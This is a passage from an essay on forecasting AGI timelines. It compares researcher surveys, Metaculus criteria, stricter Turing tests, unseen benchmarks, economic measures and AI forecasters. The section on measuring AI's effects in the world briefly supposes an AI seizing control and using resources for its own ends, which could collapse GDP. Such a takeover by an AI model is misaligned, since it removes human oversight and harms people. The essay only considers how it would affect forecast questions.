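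The survey they rely on most, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked some about high-level machine intelligence, the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

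| Milestone | 50% date in 2022 survey | 50% date in 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

Both dates moved earlier, but in the 2023 survey they are still 69 years apart. This is strange, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made automation seem harder. They may also have pictured more physical work, or imagined employers adopting the machines, although the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment, which the question's wording rules out.

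Forecasts also depend on the form of answer requested. In one survey, researchers asked to name the year when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing gave an aggregate date 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. The dates differed this much even though the survey, unlike the Metaculus criteria, left no doubt about whether the machines would be general.

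The shared movement therefore supports the claim that AGI is closer than people used to think more strongly than it supports any particular year. The two sets of forecasts are also less independent than they look, because survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters were reacting to the same new models.

Sarma and colleagues think that definitions explain much, but not all, of the disagreement about timelines. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues also argue that platforms' need for checkable criteria narrows the target and probably makes their dates too early compared with surveys. That is plausible for the weak question, but the strong question's robotics test may push its dates later.

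### Questions that start from AGI

Some forecasts about AI risk start from the arrival of AGI. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) covers the time from then until the first superintelligent AI is created. By late October 2026 the median was 28.1 months, with quartiles of 8.45 and 117. How well this estimates the time people would have to prepare depends on when the count begins. Suppose a tuned model passes the weak tests, a true AGI follows two years later, and superintelligence comes four months after that. The answer would be 28 months, although the interval that matters for safety was only four.

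The medians are also inconsistent with each other. Adding the 28.1-month median for superintelligence to the October median for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the October median for strong AGI. Medians don't add exactly, and the long tail of late dates would make a proper combined estimate later. The questions also drew different forecasters, with 357 on superintelligence and about 1,900 on strong AGI. Even so, the mismatch is a reason not to build a timeline by adding the medians together.

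The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) opened in July 2024. The forecast stood at 2% in October 2025 and at 1%, from 168 forecasters, a year later. This figure could be misleadingly reassuring if a system that wasn't AGI met the criteria and started the five years. They could then end before AGI existed, and human survival would not be evidence either way about whether AGI is safe.

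The question has another flaw that even a perfect definition of AGI would not fix. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to resolve it, so forecasters can only be scored if humanity survives. In that case, a forecaster who believes the risk is 20% would score better by entering 1% than by entering 20%. Forecasters therefore maximize their points by entering the lowest number the site allows, whatever they believe.

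Many people probably answer honestly anyway, since the points are worth little. Early on, when 70 people had forecast, the Metaculus median was 1.0% but the mean was 13.2%. Nine people at 99% and everyone else at 1% would produce roughly that mean. A substantial minority may therefore have been very worried, but the published median didn't reflect their forecasts, and no future resolution could show that they were right.

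## Proposed repairs and what each gives up

Forecasters and their critics have suggested many replacements for the Metaculus criteria, from a harder Turing test to dropping AGI as the target. An ideal replacement would be hard to satisfy by tuning a system to it, resolve without dispute and early enough to be useful, and measure something people care about, but none of the proposals does all of this.

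### A harder Turing test

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote a stricter Turing test for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means that the machine communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that every judge and human participant has an expert-level understanding of current AI and the ways it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges genuinely try to unmask the machine and the human participants to show that they are human. The test can use any medium that allows natural language.

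The strong AGI question already requires a two-hour adversarial test, so Barnett's main additions are the expertise requirement and an explicit pass rule. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, 20% is one person, so the machine passes if at least half the judges rate it above at least one human. If each judge only names the participant most likely to be the machine, it passes when at least half of them name a human.

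Under this rule, a perfect imitation of a person is very unlikely to fail through bad luck, whereas it easily could in the Loebner contest. Each judge would rank it last one time in six, so with four independent judges it would pass 98% of the time. But the rule also passes machines that are noticeably different from people. A machine can pass even if judges pick it out half the time, which is three times as often as they would by guessing at random.

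The rule doesn't specify the number of judges, the number of human participants, or how many times a developer can try, all of which affect how hard it is to pass. Suppose judges correctly identify a machine 70% of the time. With four judges and five human participants, the machine has a 35% chance of passing. If its developer runs five such tests, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one. It would almost certainly fail a single test with a hundred judges. With four judges and only one human participant, a perfect imitation would do no better than under the looser Loebner rule.

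Metaculus' administrators therefore still have a lot to decide. The question resolves when a credible document reports a pass, provided the administrators consider the test well designed. They would have to decide who counts as an expert and would try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules.

Tuning a model to pass this test is even harder than for an ordinary Turing test, because the judges know where models tend to fail. But the test is also more likely to give a false negative. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong records, raised the bar further by requiring a system capable of passing an adversarial test against a top-5% human who can consult experts. One reader objected that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. A system that passed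 might also have little economic effect, if it was too expensive or regulators held it back. Samotsvety's definition requires only that a system be capable of passing, so nobody has to organise the test, but this leaves forecasters to judge whether an untested system could pass.

### Tests that developers haven't seen

In 2022, Metaculus' *Annual AGI benchmarking event* proposed testing the most general AI systems once a year on new tasks that developers would not see in advance, so that nobody could tune a system for them. François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles, calls the ability to handle such tasks "developer-aware generalization". The event would measure generality on a scale instead of declaring a system general or not, and the scale would be fine enough to rank the weakly general systems of the time. Each forecasting question would last one year, so forecasters could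 learn from their mistakes every year.

This would deal with tuning and slow feedback, but it would make long-range forecasts harder to define. A forecast that AI will score 90% in 2032 means little before anyone has written the 2032 tasks, unless the organisers promise to keep the difficulty constant, perhaps by comparison with human scores. The tasks also have to be worth testing. One commenter wanted to know whether an AI could react correctly to an unfamiliar road sign while driving, but noted that it is hard to turn such a test into a benchmark.

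A commenter associated with the think tank Rethink Priorities feared that a publicised contest would encourage developers to chase higher scores and so speed up AI capabilities. At least three colleagues agreed, though all of them held the view weakly. Metaculus called the concern "important and valid" and said it should not go ahead before considering the consequences and consulting disinterested people. Metaculus doesn't seem to have held the contest. The objection is weaker now that developers compete on dozens of public benchmarks, since one more would probably make little difference.

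Secrecy is also hard to maintain. When a model runs on its developer's servers, testers have to send the tasks there, and one commenter suggested that companies could agree not to record them. Sarma and colleagues describe a worse breach of independence, in which OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score. Sarma and colleagues recommend monthly updates, tasks that a program generates during the test, strict control over who can see hidden questions, and testers who are independent of the big labs.

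### Leaving the decision to people

A person who is free to ignore the written criteria can refuse to count a system that a developer has obviously tuned for the test. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put this idea into a forecasting question. It was about whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports these median forecasts:

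| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters (27–32 people) | All experts (12–15 people) | Domain experts only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85.0% | 87.0% |

The tournament also had a question about when a unified system would pass four tests much like those in the strong AGI question, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060. If their probability for Bostrom's verdict rises steadily between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years later. For the experts, the same calculation gives a gap of about ten years. Forecasters apparently expected a system to pass the tests well before it convinced Bostrom, which supports the critics' worry about false positives. But the groups were small, and they made their forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT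 came out.

A named authority can settle a question with one sentence, but forecasters then have to predict that person's opinions as well as the technology. A question that runs to 2100 also needs a substitute for Bostrom, who would be 127 by then. A company's statement is even easier to check. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the question resolved as "No" without anyone having to define AGI. But anyone forecasting what OpenAI will announce is mostly predicting its public relations.

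A panel of independent members depends less on one person's views. The weak AGI question's author picks its panel, so agreement among the members would not be very reassuring. A larger panel chosen by someone else would be more credible, and forecasters could predict what share of its members will say that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute already does something similar with its expert panel and three scenarios of AI progress, although a critic pointed out that members cannot reject all three. Administrators have less reason than an author to favour one outcome, but their job is to apply the written criteria, so they are better placed to catch a rigged test than to decide what AGI is.

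Discretion also makes it harder for forecasters to know what they are predicting. The creator of the Manifold market *In what year will we have AGI* wanted to follow the spirit of the question, and considered passing Barnett's test necessary but not sufficient. The creator told traders in capital letters not to trade until they had asked enough clarifying questions. Manifold accepts many questions that would be too loose for Metaculus, so *Long list of AI questions* calls the boundary between questions that suit a forecasting tournament and questions that nobody could reasonably resolve "fairly arbitrary".

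### Measuring what AI does in the world

Another option is to replace tests with consequences, such as paid work, automated research or economic growth. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, already measures how well AI agents do paid work. It gives them real freelance projects that people had been paid to do and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in the original study scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

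Astra had nearly perfect results on some of the hardest mathematics and puzzle benchmarks but failed at about four in five freelance projects, which shows why such a measure is useful. However, the index covers only work that people can do remotely, and a developer could tune a model for it. The 41.3% figure doesn't mean that AI could replace two-fifths of freelancers, because a client would still have to check which projects it had done well. Someone would also have to choose the score that counts as AGI.

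Automated AI research may matter more than freelance work to people worried about AI risk, because AI that improves AI could speed up all later progress. In the argument over tuned systems, fergusq suggested that Colbourn forecast automated research directly and require "significant and quantifiable breakthroughs". Outsiders would find it hard to resolve such a question. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the share of code and experiments that AI agents complete, but labs keep most of that information private. Even complete records might overstate automation, since AI could write nearly all of a lab's code while people still chose what to study.

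Colbourn objected that by the time AI matched the best researchers at AI companies, humanity might already have passed "the point of no return". This is a strong reason to act before the question resolves, but a weaker reason not to ask it, because people can use a forecast years before the event. Adding questions with lower thresholds would also help. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments rethink their plans if AI automates more than 50% of AI research, and a forecasting site could start with questions about 10% or 25%.

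Economic growth is the hardest of these measures to game, since a developer can't tune a model to pass it without raising world GDP. One common threshold is a year in which world GDP is more than 15% above its previous record, a rate that would double the economy in about five years. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave this a 2.75% chance of happening by 2100, and the experts gave it 19%. The superforecasters put the chance of Bostrom affirming by 2100 that AGI exists at 74.8%, so most of them must have thought that AGI could arrive without explosive growth.

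Economic growth also lags behind capability. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity, and regulation or slow-moving companies might similarly delay AI's effects. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher, points out that it can also be unclear which AI to credit. Suppose the AI of 2025 would have transformed the economy over ten years, but better AI arrives in 2026 and does it in one. The 2026 system caused the change, although the earlier one was already capable of it.

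GDP might collapse if AI seized control, so a question based on GDP could miss the takeover. Barnett therefore wrote a question on the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year. Energy use could also rise that much if AI took over and used the resources for its own ends, but by then people could do little with the answer.

Consequences may also be harder to predict than test scores. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) compares the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, with its political and cultural ones. The technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, mostly held up, while most of the others didn't.

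### Several smaller questions

Stein-Perlman would rather stop using AGI as the target, because the term has no standard definition and people care directly about what AI can do and whether it is dangerous, not about how general it is. Stein-Perlman thinks the usual alternatives are not much better. For example, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would probably arrive after the developments that matter most. It may be more useful to know when AI will reach various lesser capabilities, in what order and how far apart, though Stein-Perlman admits to having no settled list of them.

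Sarma and colleagues call for frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would resolve early and show which forecasters deserve more weight. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which his own forecasts and those of the Metaculus community were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

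Smaller questions can still be hard to forecast. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) examines questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. According to Open Philanthropy, the Metaculus forecasts only narrowly beat chance and did worse than the site's average for questions about quantities, despite the prize money. There was no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead did worse than forecasts less than a year ahead, which is mildly encouraging for Sarma and colleagues' proposal.

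A question can also be clear but uninformative about AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 questions intended to be informative. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and a question has a 30% chance of resolving as "Yes". The question is informative if a "Yes" would raise that person's estimate to 40% and a "No" would lower it to about 11%. If the estimate would stay at 20% either way, the question is uninformative.

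Writing so many questions used to take a lot of human work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 questions, then filter out weak ones and duplicates until 1,499 remained. An expert checked a sample of 100. Three needed annulling, all because a data source was unavailable, and the AI system that resolved the questions got four wrong. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the questions need annulling, compared with 8% on Metaculus, but with such a small sample the true figure could be just as high. The method suits the short, clear questions this approach needs, but it would not fix the AGI questions, because one of its filters removes anything ambiguous.

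This approach gives up a single date for AGI's arrival. Anyone who wants one has to work it out from dozens of separate forecasts.

### Asking AI forecasters

AI may soon make some of these compromises unnecessary. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay from the same month, describes an AI forecast that took five minutes and cost $8. It gave a 7% chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, close to another AI's 8.8% and a human superforecaster's 5–10%.

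A betting market needs criteria strict enough to decide who gets paid, and traders profit when those criteria differ from what the question was meant to cover. An AI forecaster doesn't profit from that difference, so a user can ask it to forecast the intended event even if nobody could grade the forecast. The user could describe AGI in ordinary language, then change the description and see how much the forecast date changes. Forecasts for fifty definitions would cost $400 at $8 each. The user could also ask how likely AGI is if the Metaculus question has resolved, and how likely it is if the question hasn't. Those two estimates are needed to correct a Metaculus forecast for bad criteria.

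Those are conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models in about late 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement. AI forecasters, like humans, have also tended to underestimate AI progress, so AGI is one of the subjects on which there is least reason to trust them.

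Without a way to grade the answers, it is also hard to know when to believe them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, which the author's movement was working towards. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. The author kept hoping, reasoning that such an unusual event was outside what AI forecasters had proved good at. That may be right, but someone trying to avoid bad news would say the same thing.

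The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to check some of these answers with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what the change caused, then compare that with the AI's forecast. This could show whether an AI understands cause and effect, but not whether it understands what a user means by AGI, because events in the game are clearly defined.
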